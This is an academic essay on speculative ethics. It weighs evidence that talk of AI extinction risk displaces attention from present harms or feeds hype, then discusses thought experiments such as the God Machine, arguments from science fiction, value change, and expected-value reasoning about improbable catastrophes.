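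The best argument for the presumption is that ethicists do not judge their own topics impartially. If novelty and funding draw them towards imagined technologies, a presumption against studying those technologies may produce better choices than an instruction to maximise value. But it would be a correction for a known bias, so its strength should depend on how large the bias is.

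## Whether speculation displaces present concerns and feeds hype

How strongly ethicists should presume against speculative topics depends partly on facts that neither Roache nor her critics measured. Nordmann and Rip made the factual claims that attention to remote futures reduces attention to present problems, and that ethicists who discuss a promised technology make the promise more believable. Critics have since made both criticisms of people who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI already posed risks, and *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to them. Writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a case similar to *Nature*'s in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*.

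In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) calls the complaint about displaced attention "wrong on every level". Attention depends partly on political skill, and he says that whether one cause crowds out another is an empirical matter. He is right about that, but it means the critics may be correct, perhaps about some kinds of attention and not others. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a ministry can't spend the same money on both, so a finding about public concern doesn't settle whether speculation diverts researchers' time, funding or policy.

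### Public concern

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report the most direct test in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 different people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ in topic but not in tone.

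Participants in the first experiment then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. The second experiment split that question in two, asking how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and the third asked for all three ratings. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read about it should have given immediate harms lower ratings. These were the changes:

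| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

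The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they tested dozens of hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear change is that people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing immediate harms.

The fall of 0.42 in perceived impact is the only result that fits the distraction hypothesis, and it narrowly misses statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no similar fall, but it didn't exactly repeat the second. Participants in the second experiment rated one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them. It seems best to treat the fall as an unconfirmed hint.

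Ratings also don't capture the scarcity that the critics have in mind. Someone can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, and only has to choose between them when signing a petition or deciding how to vote. Participants read five headlines once, whereas newspaper readers have seen such stories for years. The headlines also presented existential threats without belittling other problems, but some prominent people do compare them. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton telling *Rolling Stone* that being replaced as the apex intelligence is a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. A message like that might lower concern about bias even if a headline about extinction doesn't.

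Hoes was careful to say in the University of Zurich's announcement that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, goes further and treats the claim of distraction as false. The experiments can't support that stronger claim because they didn't examine how researchers choose topics or how funders divide a budget.

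Later studies compare how well different warnings about AI mobilise people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them and existential risk the least, according to the Centre for Future Generations' summary of the work, *AI risk communication for public mobilization*. Extinction also came last in a randomised trial that the Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026, reported in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. If talk of extinction moves so few people to act, it is unlikely to be drawing supporters away from other campaigns. But neither study measured whether hearing one warning weakens the response to another.

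### Researchers' time

Silva and Oduro, who believe that AI safety is overshadowing AI ethics, provide the best figures on research. They used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 (from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total), while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213.

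In those counts, ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the total nearly tripled, so ethics had a somewhat larger share at the end than at the beginning. The critics' case looks stronger at the seven conferences that aren't devoted to ethics, where the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025 and safety had overtaken it. We can't tell from the counts whether ethics would have grown faster there without competition from safety.

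It is also doubtful that much of this safety research is speculative. Nearly three-quarters of it concerns how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave as intended, all of which researchers can study in existing systems. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Fear of a distant catastrophe may have motivated some of the other papers and helped them get funding, but if anything was crowding out ethics at these conferences, it was mostly not the study of imagined futures.

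Silva and Oduro are mainly concerned with harm to Black people, which safety researchers almost entirely ignore. Eight safety papers mention race, and none names a Black community. This is a serious complaint about what safety researchers count as harm, but it isn't evidence of displacement, because ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69 and kept roughly the same share of ethics research.

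Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics. They describe the argument that existential risk diverts talent and money from present harms, but they don't try to settle it. If the two fields consist of different people, a safety paper seldom replaces an ethics paper by the same author, and the fields are more likely to compete for new students and jobs. But by their keyword measure, about half of the authors with two or more papers had published in both fields, so many researchers could presumably have spent more time on either.

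Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, explains the neglect of present problems differently. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his complaint that academics who publicly deplore the harms of technology often study "emerging" devices, which few people use yet, instead of those causing the harm. On this account, novelty attracts these academics, who might neglect the same problems even if nobody mentioned extinction.

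### Funding and policy

Displacement is most plausible in policymaking, where budgets and legislative time are limited, but the evidence is thinner. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Bareis and Ackerl hold that the story of catastrophic AI already shapes policy decisions and locks governments into them.

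*Talking Existential Risk into Being* (Westerstrand et al., 2024) points out that the British government disbanded its independent advisory board on AI ethics in September 2023 without a public announcement. At the time, the government was hiring safety researchers for a new taskforce on the most advanced systems, led by a technology investor who thought "God-like AI" might be near. The timing fits the critics' account, but it doesn't establish that ministers closed the board because of the taskforce, or that spending on present harms fell. Not everyone in Westminster accepted the new priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a House of Lords warning that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

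American state legislatures look quite different. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state AI committees with research on human–computer interaction and related subjects. Of the research papers, 48% dealt with AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals. None of the committee reports discussed this, while 44% discussed misinformation. If the committees neglected other issues, it was not because they were focused on an AI takeover. The gap between the papers and the reports is also a reason not to infer what legislators care about from what researchers publish.

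To show that funding was displaced, someone would have to trace what was cut, or never begun, when money went to catastrophic risk. That work might have had nothing to do with AI. If a donor would otherwise have bought malaria nets, the donation took help from people at risk of malaria but no funding from AI ethics.

### How ethicists lend credibility

Critics charge that ethical discussion feeds hype. Nordmann and Rip observe that funders support work on the ethics of nanotechnology partly to build trust and anticipate objections. When philosophers then debate who may use a thought-reading implant, they make it seem more credible to others that engineers will build one, which is why the most visionary promoters are the first to call for ethical debate.

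Nordmann finds this pattern in *Better Humans*, a collection of essays on enhancement. The collection presents advocates first and critics second, and the existence of a debate makes the technology seem to be on its way. The editors' practical suggestions include studying the effects on population and the use of performance enhancers in schools. Nordmann thinks they should first have suggested finding out which new capabilities people could expect.

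Vinsel calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype". The critic accepts the promoter's claim that a technology will transform everything, but says the change will be for the worse. UMBAU's *Don’t Believe the (Criti)-hype* applies the idea to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing the most powerful AI models, and faults the media for repeating the letter's dramatic claims uncritically. The title of a Vice podcast with Vinsel, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, states the popular version of the charge.

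Westerstrand and co-authors make the case at greater length. They criticise the argument that machines more intelligent than humans are possible, if not inevitable, and could cause human extinction if nobody controls them. They assess it by three standards from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that a speaker's claim should be true, sincere and right by the norms that apply. They think the argument is false because it rests on a confused picture of the mind as a product of brain matter. They doubt its sincerity because many of the people who make it stand to profit. OpenAI's chief executive, for example, warned about artificial general intelligence while leading a company whose mission was to build it, and describing a technology as powerful enough to end the world makes it sound worth investing in. They question the argument's rightness because it relies on a disputed ethics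 of maximising benefit in the far future.

The profit motive is a good reason to check what executives say, but their warnings may still be true, just as a disease may be dangerous even though a vaccine manufacturer profits when people fear it. Westerstrand and co-authors accept that some speakers are sincere, so their case depends mostly on their first objection, and a warning about machine capabilities is hype only if it exaggerates them. The critics' evidence on this point is dated. Hanna and Bender (2023), in Scientific American, complained that "AI doomers" relied on OpenAI's claims about GPT-4, which outsiders couldn't test without knowing its training data. That was a fair objection to relying on a company's report, but outsiders have since been able to try much stronger models themselves. Lazar says that shouting "hype" doesn't answer demonstrated progress, and that an accurate description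 of AI may now need language that once sounded exaggerated.

Some evidence suggests that warnings make AI seem more powerful. In Hoes and Gilardi's first and third experiments, headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of causing" it, so they may have changed their minds about likelihood as well as power. The result supports the first step of the critics' mechanism, but it doesn't show whether readers ended up with an exaggerated view of AI or became more eager to buy or fund it. Nordmann and Rip themselves worried that fears about futuristic visions could cast a shadow over all nanoscience, which would work against its promoters.

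### Conditional claims and their audiences

Lazar also argues that openly conditional projections "cannot plausibly contribute to AI hype". His example is AI agents that carry out complex tasks without direct supervision. They might remain too unreliable for most work, come to do whatever a competent person can do at a computer, or go well beyond that. He asks what would follow in each case, given today's companies and laws. An ethicist who does this isn't claiming that the agents will work, and so isn't promoting them.

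This is true of what the ethicist writes, but hype depends on what people take away from it. Two of Nordmann's examples suggest how the two can differ. The philosophers James Moor and John Weckert wrote that someone could "theoretically" tap a person's brain activity without the person knowing, and added that reading thoughts might be difficult. In November 2006 a German conference of legal and data-protection experts discussed the privacy of brain images with far fewer qualifications. Nordmann doesn't trace the conference's theme to Moor and Weckert, so we can't conclude that their caution was lost as the idea spread. One speaker also challenged the conference's premise, which suggests that an audience can recognize when a claim is still hypothetical.

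In another example, Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, defended his warnings about AI at the United Nations in September 2023 by quoting a statement, signed by hundreds of experts and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dowden called this an "expert consensus", but Westerstrand and co-authors object that he left out the experts who disagree. The statement also gave no probability. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as human extinction at 5%. Listeners who heard that figure would have known that the experts were worried but that most did not expect the worst.

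So Lazar's "cannot" is too strong. Ethicists aren't to blame for every careless headline, but they can predict some of them and put the condition and a rough probability in the sentence journalists are most likely to quote. Researchers could test how much this helps by giving people the same scenario with and without the qualifications and asking them a week later how likely they think it is.

An ethicist's choice of topic suggests that a scenario is plausible, even to listeners who remember the "if". When a doctor says "if this lump is cancer, we will operate", the patient reasonably concludes that the doctor considers cancer possible. Ethicists who spend a year on AI agents give a similar signal. Lazar could accept this, because he recommends studying plausible extensions of present systems, and making a plausible development seem plausible is not misleading. The signal is misleading when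 an ethicist picks a scenario because it is exciting or because a company has offered to fund the work, and careful use of "if" will not correct that impression.

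## Imagined technologies as a means of clarifying values

An ethicist can also discuss an imagined technology without suggesting that anyone will ever build it. The aim is then value clarification, which means using an imagined case to find out what we care about and why. Nordmann accepted this use of thought experiments, and Roache called incredible scenarios one of the most effective ways of discovering deeply held values. The reasoning behind it goes roughly like this:

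Premise 1: How people judge an imagined case depends partly on what they value.

Premise 2: If changing one feature of the case changes their judgment, that feature probably matters to them.

Premise 3: Neither the judgment nor the comparison depends on how likely the case is.

Conclusion: An imagined technology can teach us about our values even if nobody ever builds it.

Johnson and Romanis illustrate the method with a case by the philosopher James Rachels, who asked whether killing someone is worse in itself than letting them die. Smith and Jones will each gain money if a six-year-old cousin dies. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but his cousin slips, hits his head and falls unconscious into the water, and Jones lets him drown. Rachels kept the motives and the outcome the same so that only the difference between killing and letting die remained. If we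 condemn the two men equally, that difference seems not to matter by itself, and we can judge the case without knowing how often such things happen.

An imagined technology can separate things that always come together in ordinary life. The police can't prevent murders without prisons and some wrongful arrests, so when people object to strict policing, it is hard to tell whether they dislike these harms or the loss of freedom itself. If we imagine a machine that prevents murders without arresting anyone, we can judge the loss of freedom on its own.

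### The God Machine

The philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined such a machine in 2012. They support research into "moral bioenhancement", the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people behave more morally. The philosopher John Harris had objected that such enhancement would take away our freedom to do wrong, which he called the freedom to fall.

The God Machine is an imagined computer that monitors everybody's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing. When someone has just decided, or is about to decide, to commit murder, torture or rape, the machine changes their mind or makes them forget the idea. It ignores petty theft and tax evasion because, as Persson and Savulescu (2016) explain in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, interfering with freedom is bad in itself and can be justified only by preventing something worse.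 They doubt that the machine will ever exist. Most people recoil from the idea, and Persson and Savulescu want to know whether there is a good reason to. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, gives the machine as an example of a technology that philosophers discuss purely as a thought experiment.

Most people never try to kill anybody, so the machine would monitor them without intervening. Persson and Savulescu, following the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, argue that such people deserve as much credit for behaving well as they would without the machine. They make the same decisions for the same reasons, and the machine plays no part in either.

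A machine that makes serious crimes impossible does take a freedom away from would-be murderers. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the wider debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's original answer, which is that the law already forbids these crimes and any loss from making them impossible "would be outweighed by the fact that there are no victims". Thomas Douglas, in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, recalls a standard explanation of why a good God permits evil: the freedom to do evil is worth more than the harm it allows. Anyone who accepts that explanation, as many religious believers do, has a reason to leave the machine switched off. Persson and Savulescu side with Ivan Karamazov, the character in Dostoevsky's novel who asks why people should learn about good and evil if that requires a child's torture.

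Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, replies that a freedom can matter even if nobody uses it. In one of his examples, officials secretly cancel the passport of someone who never tries to travel. In another, a dying patient hoards painkillers for a possible suicide, someone replaces them with sugar pills, and the patient dies naturally without touching them. Harris thinks both people have lost something. That seems right, but people might have good reasons to travel or to end their suffering, and it is hard to think of a good reason to want to keep open the option of torturing a child. Still, his examples show that Persson and Savulescu can't defend the machine merely by pointing out that it is usually idle. They also have to argue that the options it removes are worth very little, and they do argue this.

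In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2013) raises a different worry about the God Machine. He compares it to the political philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a kind slave-owner who never interferes with his slaves but could. Most of us think the slaves are unfree because he has that power. The techniques that let the God Machine remove a murderous intention would also let it control any other motive, so everyone is always in its power.

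Persson and Savulescu later suggested that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents. This would help with borderline cases, but they would also have the machine stop the assembly's members from allowing the killing and torture of innocent people. If two God Machines prevented exactly the same crimes, but one answered to voters and the other to a dictator, would-be murderers would lose the same options under both. Someone who minded the dictator's machine much more would therefore be worried about who holds power.

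Garry Young, in *Objections to the God machine thought experiment*, adds that people apparently could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from terrible acts. The machine works unnoticed, so a man who thought of killing his brother and then dropped the idea would never know whether he had restrained himself.

The objection that the God Machine would take away our freedom therefore covers several different complaints. A person may care about acting for their own reasons, which the machine mostly leaves alone, about having certain options, about being in nobody's power, or about knowing that their self-control is their own. Jonathan Pugh writes in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* that Harris often seems inconsistent about why the freedom to fall matters. The thought experiment helps us distinguish the possible answers, but it doesn't show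 how much weight each deserves.

### What else speculation can bring to light

Diane Michelfelder, a philosopher of technology, gave a more general defence in response to Nordmann and Rip. In *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011), she draws on the development of environmental ethics to argue that speculation can bring out values that people would otherwise neglect and suggest new ways to frame an issue. Perhaps most importantly, she thinks, it lets people ask questions that nobody would otherwise raise.

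A well-known thought experiment in environmental ethics points to a neglected value. In the 1970s Richard Routley imagined the last man on earth destroying every other living thing before he dies. No human is left to suffer from this, but many people still think it would be wrong. If they are right, nature has some value besides its usefulness to us.

Speculating about a technology can change how people frame an issue. One example is the artificial placenta, a device that might one day allow a fetus to develop outside the body. Johnson and Romanis point out that writers on pregnancy often describe the interests of the pregnant person and the fetus as conflicting. Romanis and others asked what would happen if people who thought this way had artificial placentas. They concluded that the device could become another means of coercing pregnant people, and that we should stop describing pregnancy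 as a conflict. Claire Horn imagined a related scenario in which white women could choose between pregnancy and the device, while Black women were forced to use it.

Evidence that doctors treat Black women worse today has to come from research on existing care, and Horn's scenario then makes that inequality more vivid. Society may change before a device can replace pregnancy, but Johnson and Romanis argue that this matters only if the purpose is to decide what to do when the device arrives. Imagining it in today's hospitals is right for Horn's purpose.

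Imagined technologies can also prompt questions that nobody would otherwise raise. The philosopher Ian Stoner, for example, asks how we should value labour in a world where it has no market value. People who need wages have an obvious reason to work, so they seldom have to ask what else they get from it. But we could also learn something about this from people who have retired or inherited a fortune. Michelfelder's reasons show that speculation can be useful, but not that it is the only or best way to learn these things. Clarifying values also takes up ethicists' time, so Nordmann and Rip's complaint that speculation takes time away from other work still applies, though less strongly to a short thought experiment than to a research programme.

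### Arguing from science fiction

In *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, Stoner (2020) argues that ethicists should use good science fiction much as medical ethicists use case histories. His example is Eileen Gunn's 1988 story "Stable Strategies for Middle Management", in which Margaret, an office worker, buys an insect-based genetic enhancement to help her become the boss. Her tongue turns into a stiletto, she grows compound eyes, and she becomes less patient and less interested in sex and television. Eventually she bites off her boss's head and thinks this should help her career.

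Margaret gets exactly what she paid for, so the story is not about unexpected side effects. Stoner thinks her mistake is that a life of corporate power doesn't suit her, and the enhancement makes it harder for her to outgrow the ambition. He reasons by analogy:

Premise 1: Radical enhancement is probably a mistake for Margaret, judged by her own good.

Premise 2: The rest of us are not meaningfully different from her.

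Conclusion: Radical enhancement would probably be a mistake for us too.

He calls an enhancement "radical" if it removes or drastically weakens a biological limit, and he is concerned with those that people want as a means to their goals, such as an enormous increase in intelligence or healthy lifespan. He supports the second premise by citing psychologists who found that people of all ages believe they have changed a lot but will change little in future. He also remembers that at sixteen he would gladly have dulled his curiosity about everything else to become a better footballer, but he gave up the sport before he was eighteen because too many other things interested him.

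An enthusiast might reply that a longer life, unlike insect mouthparts, is useful whatever you come to value. Stoner answers that such general-purpose enhancements are more speculative than narrow ones, which we would probably have to live with first. He adds that even eternal youth isn't neutral, since Montaigne and Bernard Williams thought that the desire for it fades, or should fade, with maturity. This second answer is not very convincing, because someone who came to agree with Williams could stop the treatment if its effects wore off, while Margaret is stuck with her stiletto tongue. Greater intelligence might even help people notice that they want the wrong things. The analogy works best for enhancements that are narrow and hard to reverse.

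Gunn also wrote the story as a dark joke at Margaret's expense. Another author could have invented an enhancement that made her more curious and led her to leave the company, and readers would then have judged her choice differently. Stoner cites Alberto Giubilini and Sagar Sanyal's observation that the few appeals to fiction in this debate tend to come from opponents of enhancement. He replies that fiction only supplies the judgments from which an argument starts. But whoever chooses the story largely chooses those judgments. Gunn's story shows one way that getting what you want can be bad for you. We can't learn from it how often that would happen, so Stoner has to rely on the psychology to support the "probably" in his conclusion. Ethicists who use this method should also look for a story in which the enhancement turns out well.

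Stoner has good reasons for preferring cases to general principles. Some ethicists assess new technologies with a checklist of values, but they can't apply it without facts about the technology, and those facts don't exist yet. In fiction, the author supplies them. Philosophers usually design their own one-paragraph examples to test a particular belief, but with a future technology we often don't know in advance which values will be at stake. A long, messy story gives us more room to notice something we weren't looking for. Fiction is also unlikely to add to hype, because hardly anyone will mistake Margaret's insect genes for a forecast.

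### Whether our concepts still work in strange cases

We can learn from imagined cases only if our words and judgments remain reliable in them. Hansson quotes two philosophers who doubted that they do. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that if you imagine certain facts to be different, "you can no longer imagine the application of certain concepts", because nothing in the new circumstances corresponds to the rules for using those concepts. W. V. Quine objected to asking what is logically required for someone to remain the same person under unprecedented conditions, because doing so suggests that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". If a machine copied your mind into two new bodies, for example, there might be no correct answer about which one was you, because nobody has ever needed a rule for such a case.

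Young similarly questions whether the God Machine is intelligible at all, given how beliefs, desires and intentions depend on one another. Suppose the machine deletes a man's intention to kill his brother but leaves his hatred and his belief that he could get away with it. The man would presumably form the intention again at once. If the machine removes the hatred as well, it alters far more of his mind than its makers admit.

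Persson and Savulescu's disagreement with Harris about a locked room may be partly about words. They think that a man who wants to stay in a room, and doesn't know the door is locked, stays there freely. Harris cites John Locke's view that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Even if "freely" has no settled meaning here, as Quine would suspect, we can still ask what matters to us. A fire inspector, for example, cares whether the door is locked even if everyone inside is happy to stay. Value clarification is less exposed to Quine's objection than conceptual analysis, because we can often work out what we want without deciding what to call it.

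Hansson's own criticism concerns scope. An example is relevant to a theory only if it falls within the range of cases that the theory is meant to cover. Nobody can refute a theory about the flight of birds by studying butterflies. Yet moral philosophers tend to assume, without arguing for it, that their theories cover every imaginable creature and situation, and that their intuitions are reliable in all of them. Hansson proposes four rules:

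1. Philosophers may explore what moral theories imply if the theories and our intuitions cover all imaginable circumstances.
2. They may also explore what the theories imply within a narrower scope, such as human beings in circumstances that we have no strong reason to think impossible.
3. They should weigh the advantages of a broad scope against its disadvantages. One is that a feature added to a theory to make it more plausible in unrealistic examples may make it less plausible in real life.
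4. They should state the scope of a principle explicitly, and preferably justify it.

These rules limit the method but don't rule it out, since the first expressly permits it. How much we can learn from the God Machine depends on the claim we are testing. Some people hold that the freedom to choose between good and evil is always worth more than the harm it allows, and the machine is a fair test of that claim because the claim covers all circumstances. An infallible machine can't test a claim about how far governments should be able to control citizens' minds, because that claim concerns officials who make mistakes and abuse their power. Someone who concluded from the machine that a state may monitor thoughts whenever this prevents grave crimes would be making the mistake that Hansson's third rule warns against.

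Our intuitions about strange cases may be unreliable, but we can check them against ordinary cases that share the relevant feature, as Harris does with his cancelled passport and Sparrow with Pettit's slave-owner. An intuition that appears only when we imagine a mind-reading computer deserves less trust than one that also appears in ordinary cases. Critics complain that cases like Rachels's drowned children leave out too much, such as a doctor's duties and a patient's wishes. Johnson and Romanis reply that we can add the missing details back one at a time to see which ones change our judgment and therefore matter.

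### From values to policy

Maslen describes a typical argument about whether a surgeon should have to take a completely safe pill that removes fatigue. We can learn something from this case about what people owe to those in their care, but a medical college would need more than this to decide what to say about modafinil, an existing drug that promotes wakefulness. Modafinil has side effects, doesn't work equally well for everyone, and affects how people sleep afterwards. To get from the imagined pill to a rule, someone would have to show that the real drug improves surgery enough to justify these harms and is better than giving surgeons shorter shifts. Maslen concludes that the more an ethicist has to speculate about a technology, the more the inquiry should keep to theory.

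Stoner makes the same point with the familiar case of a terrorist who has planted a bomb and will reveal its location only under torture. If you think torture is permissible in that case, you should conclude that it isn't always wrong, but not that governments ought to let their agents torture people, because real interrogators are never in a situation like that. He therefore wants speculative ethicists to evaluate values rather than policies.

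A policy argument about a technology that doesn't exist also needs premises about how likely anyone is to build it and when, whether it would resemble the version we imagined, and whether acting now would make a difference. We could agree that a perfect God Machine would be worth having and still refuse to fund research into monitoring minds, because the research would almost certainly not produce a perfect machine and might well produce a bad one. Sparrow argues that any technology able to alter people's motives reliably would be more likely to serve authoritarian governments that want a docile population. He thinks the God Machine teaches us little about the ethics of more mundane interventions.

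Savulescu and Persson's original article, which Dimitra Vagena translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού* (2018), shows how much judgements about moral enhancement depend on the facts. Before they introduce the God Machine, they review evidence that real substances influence moral behaviour. In one experiment, people who had inhaled the hormone oxytocin entrusted more money to a partner. In another, people who had taken it were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own race to save a group, while people who had taken a placebo showed no significant difference. You could believe that the world needs more trust and still have good reason not to hand out oxytocin. Savulescu and Persson say that oxytocin alone could not cure discrimination or terrorism.

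Bioethicists have had particular trouble with assumptions of this kind in the debate over healthy people who take stimulants to think better. In *The value and pitfalls of speculation about science and technology in bioethics*, Racine, Martin and colleagues (2014) examine what writers in that debate assumed about how well the drugs work, how safe they are and how many people use them. They also look at the choice of terms. Calling a drug a "cognitive enhancer" already suggests that it enhances cognition. Racine and colleagues recommend that ethicists state their assumptions and how much weight they place on them, check them against research in other disciplines, and take a broad view of the issue. This is good advice for anyone making recommendations. It matters less in a pure thought experiment, where the author may stipulate that a pill works, so long as nobody later treats the stipulation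 as a finding.

Grunwald separates explorative philosophy from applied ethics, which would help readers know when not to expect rules for the clinic. Explorative philosophy includes asking what we know about a possible future, what visions of that future mean, and how they depict human beings. But Grunwald says ethical judgments about technology always rely on uncertain knowledge of the future, and there is no obvious level of uncertainty at which applied ethics becomes something else. Johnson and Romanis think speculation can also prepare for practical work by identifying questions and developing concepts before a technology is imminent. Grunwald could agree, provided someone checks the facts before drawing practical conclusions.

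Schick argues that writers on human enhancement should examine the expectations that drive research and public debate today, instead of the possible future they now study. Schick separates regulatory bioethics, which produces rules and guidelines, from prophetic bioethics, which reflects critically on where a society is heading, and places speculation in the second. In a later passage that Hansson quotes, Schick blames the ethics programme of the Human Genome Project for mixing the two. The programme had to both anticipate the social effects of genetic research and develop policies, so ethicists began drafting guidelines for technologies that existed only in their scenarios.

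Expectations already exist, so ethicists can investigate them. They can find out who is promising parents genetically improved children, who funds the promise, and what idea of a good child lies behind it. But expectations can't be the only proper object of study. To decide whether people are right to hope for a much longer life, we have to think about what such a life would be like, as well as about the people who hope for it. Hardly anyone expects a God Machine, so Schick's proposal would leave almost nothing about it to study, even though we can learn something about freedom by imagining one.

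### Values that change with the technology

So far the argument has assumed that our values stay the same while we imagine new technologies. Jeroen Hopster (2022) gives reasons to doubt this in *Future value change*. People clearly articulated sustainability as a value only in the last decades of the twentieth century. Privacy was once mainly about physical space and now largely concerns information. Chastity has lost much of its moral importance in the West since the 1960s. Technology can contribute to such changes by altering what people notice. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change* gives the example of ultrasound, which reveals something previously hidden that people then interpret in moral terms.

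This is not an objection if we want to discover what we value now, but it is a serious one if we want to know how people should live with a technology fifty years from now. Our reactions may be as poor a guide to their values as Victorian reactions would be to ours. Ethicists could imagine values changing along with technology, but they would then need a way to limit the possibilities. Hopster borrows an example from the philosopher John Danaher, a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees. Nothing we know rules out or supports such a change in values. Hopster would consider only changes that have some positive support, such as a plausible mechanism or a historical precedent. Ethicists would then need evidence again, which value clarification had seemed to make unnecessary.

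Hopster's point also complicates Stoner's argument. Stoner warns against locking in our present values because we are likely to outgrow them, which assumes that later values will usually suit us better. Moral change doesn't guarantee that, particularly when a technology causes it. Margaret worries about her enhancement at first, but stops worrying as it remakes her mind. If people who had lived under a God Machine for a century approved of it, their view would deserve some weight because they would know what life without murder is like, but we would also want to know whether they had been able to disapprove.

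## Precaution and improbable catastrophes

Another defence of speculative ethics is that even a remote chance of a bad enough outcome deserves ethical attention. This defence concerns technologies that people could build but probably won't. When philosophers use an imagined technology to clarify values, by contrast, it doesn't matter whether anyone could build it.

Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff defended the study of advanced nanotechnology in this way in a chapter of *Nanoethics*, the 2007 collection that they edited with James Moor and John Weckert. In a passage that Hansson quotes, they called the scenarios "so disruptive that they merit consideration". Nordmann and Rip replied by pointing to the opportunity cost, but the argument also needs examining on its own terms. We can set it out like this:

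Premise 1: Advanced nanotechnology is at least a remote possibility.

Premise 2: Some scenarios involving it would be extremely disruptive.

Premise 3: We ought to consider seriously any possibility of extreme disruption, however remote.

Conclusion: We ought to consider these scenarios seriously.

Lin and Allhoff support the third premise with an analogy to war. If there were even a bare possibility that a political course would lead to a war that killed millions, we would be obliged to take it seriously. They add that people once thought telephones, aeroplanes and personal computers impossible or impractical, so it may be prudent to treat most possibilities as reasonable until someone proves otherwise.

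The comparison with war is persuasive partly because wars happen and historians can explain how ordinary political decisions led to them. Nobody has comparable knowledge of molecular factories. The list of inventions contains only successes, so while it gives us reason to distrust people who call a machine impossible, it doesn't show how many of the machines they dismissed were ever built. Treating most possibilities as reasonable until disproved also shifts the burden of proof, as Nordmann complained that enthusiasts do. The more modest claim that the scenarios merit consideration could be true even if these arguments for it are weak.

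There are two ways to explain why the size of a harm might make up for its low probability. One is to multiply the harm by its probability and compare the result with other harms. The other is to adopt a precautionary principle, which calls for protection before anyone has proved the threat, and often before anyone can estimate its probability.

### Multiplying the harm by the chance

Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on earth. Multiplying the two gives 80,000 expected deaths, the average toll if the same gamble could be repeated many times. Suppose also that a dam is certain to burst and kill 10,000 people unless someone repairs it. A government that can afford only one remedy and wants to minimise expected deaths should halt the technology and let the dam burst, even though the technology would almost certainly have been harmless.

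Roache relied on this kind of reasoning when she wrote that preparing for a very unlikely event can have the best net benefits. Stich (1978) argues in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* that choosing the policy with the highest expected value is a controversial moral principle, not simply what it means to be rational. He describes a policy, such as mass vaccination with a risky vaccine, that would save 100,000 people and kill 1,000 others. Many people feel uneasy about it, and if it would kill 50,000 instead, a significant number think it would be better to let nature take its course.

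A more immediate difficulty is estimating the probability. If the chance were 1 in a million, the technology's expected death toll would be 8,000, and the government should repair the dam instead. Engineers can often distinguish between such probabilities for a familiar machine, but nobody in 2007 could have done so for molecular manufacturing.

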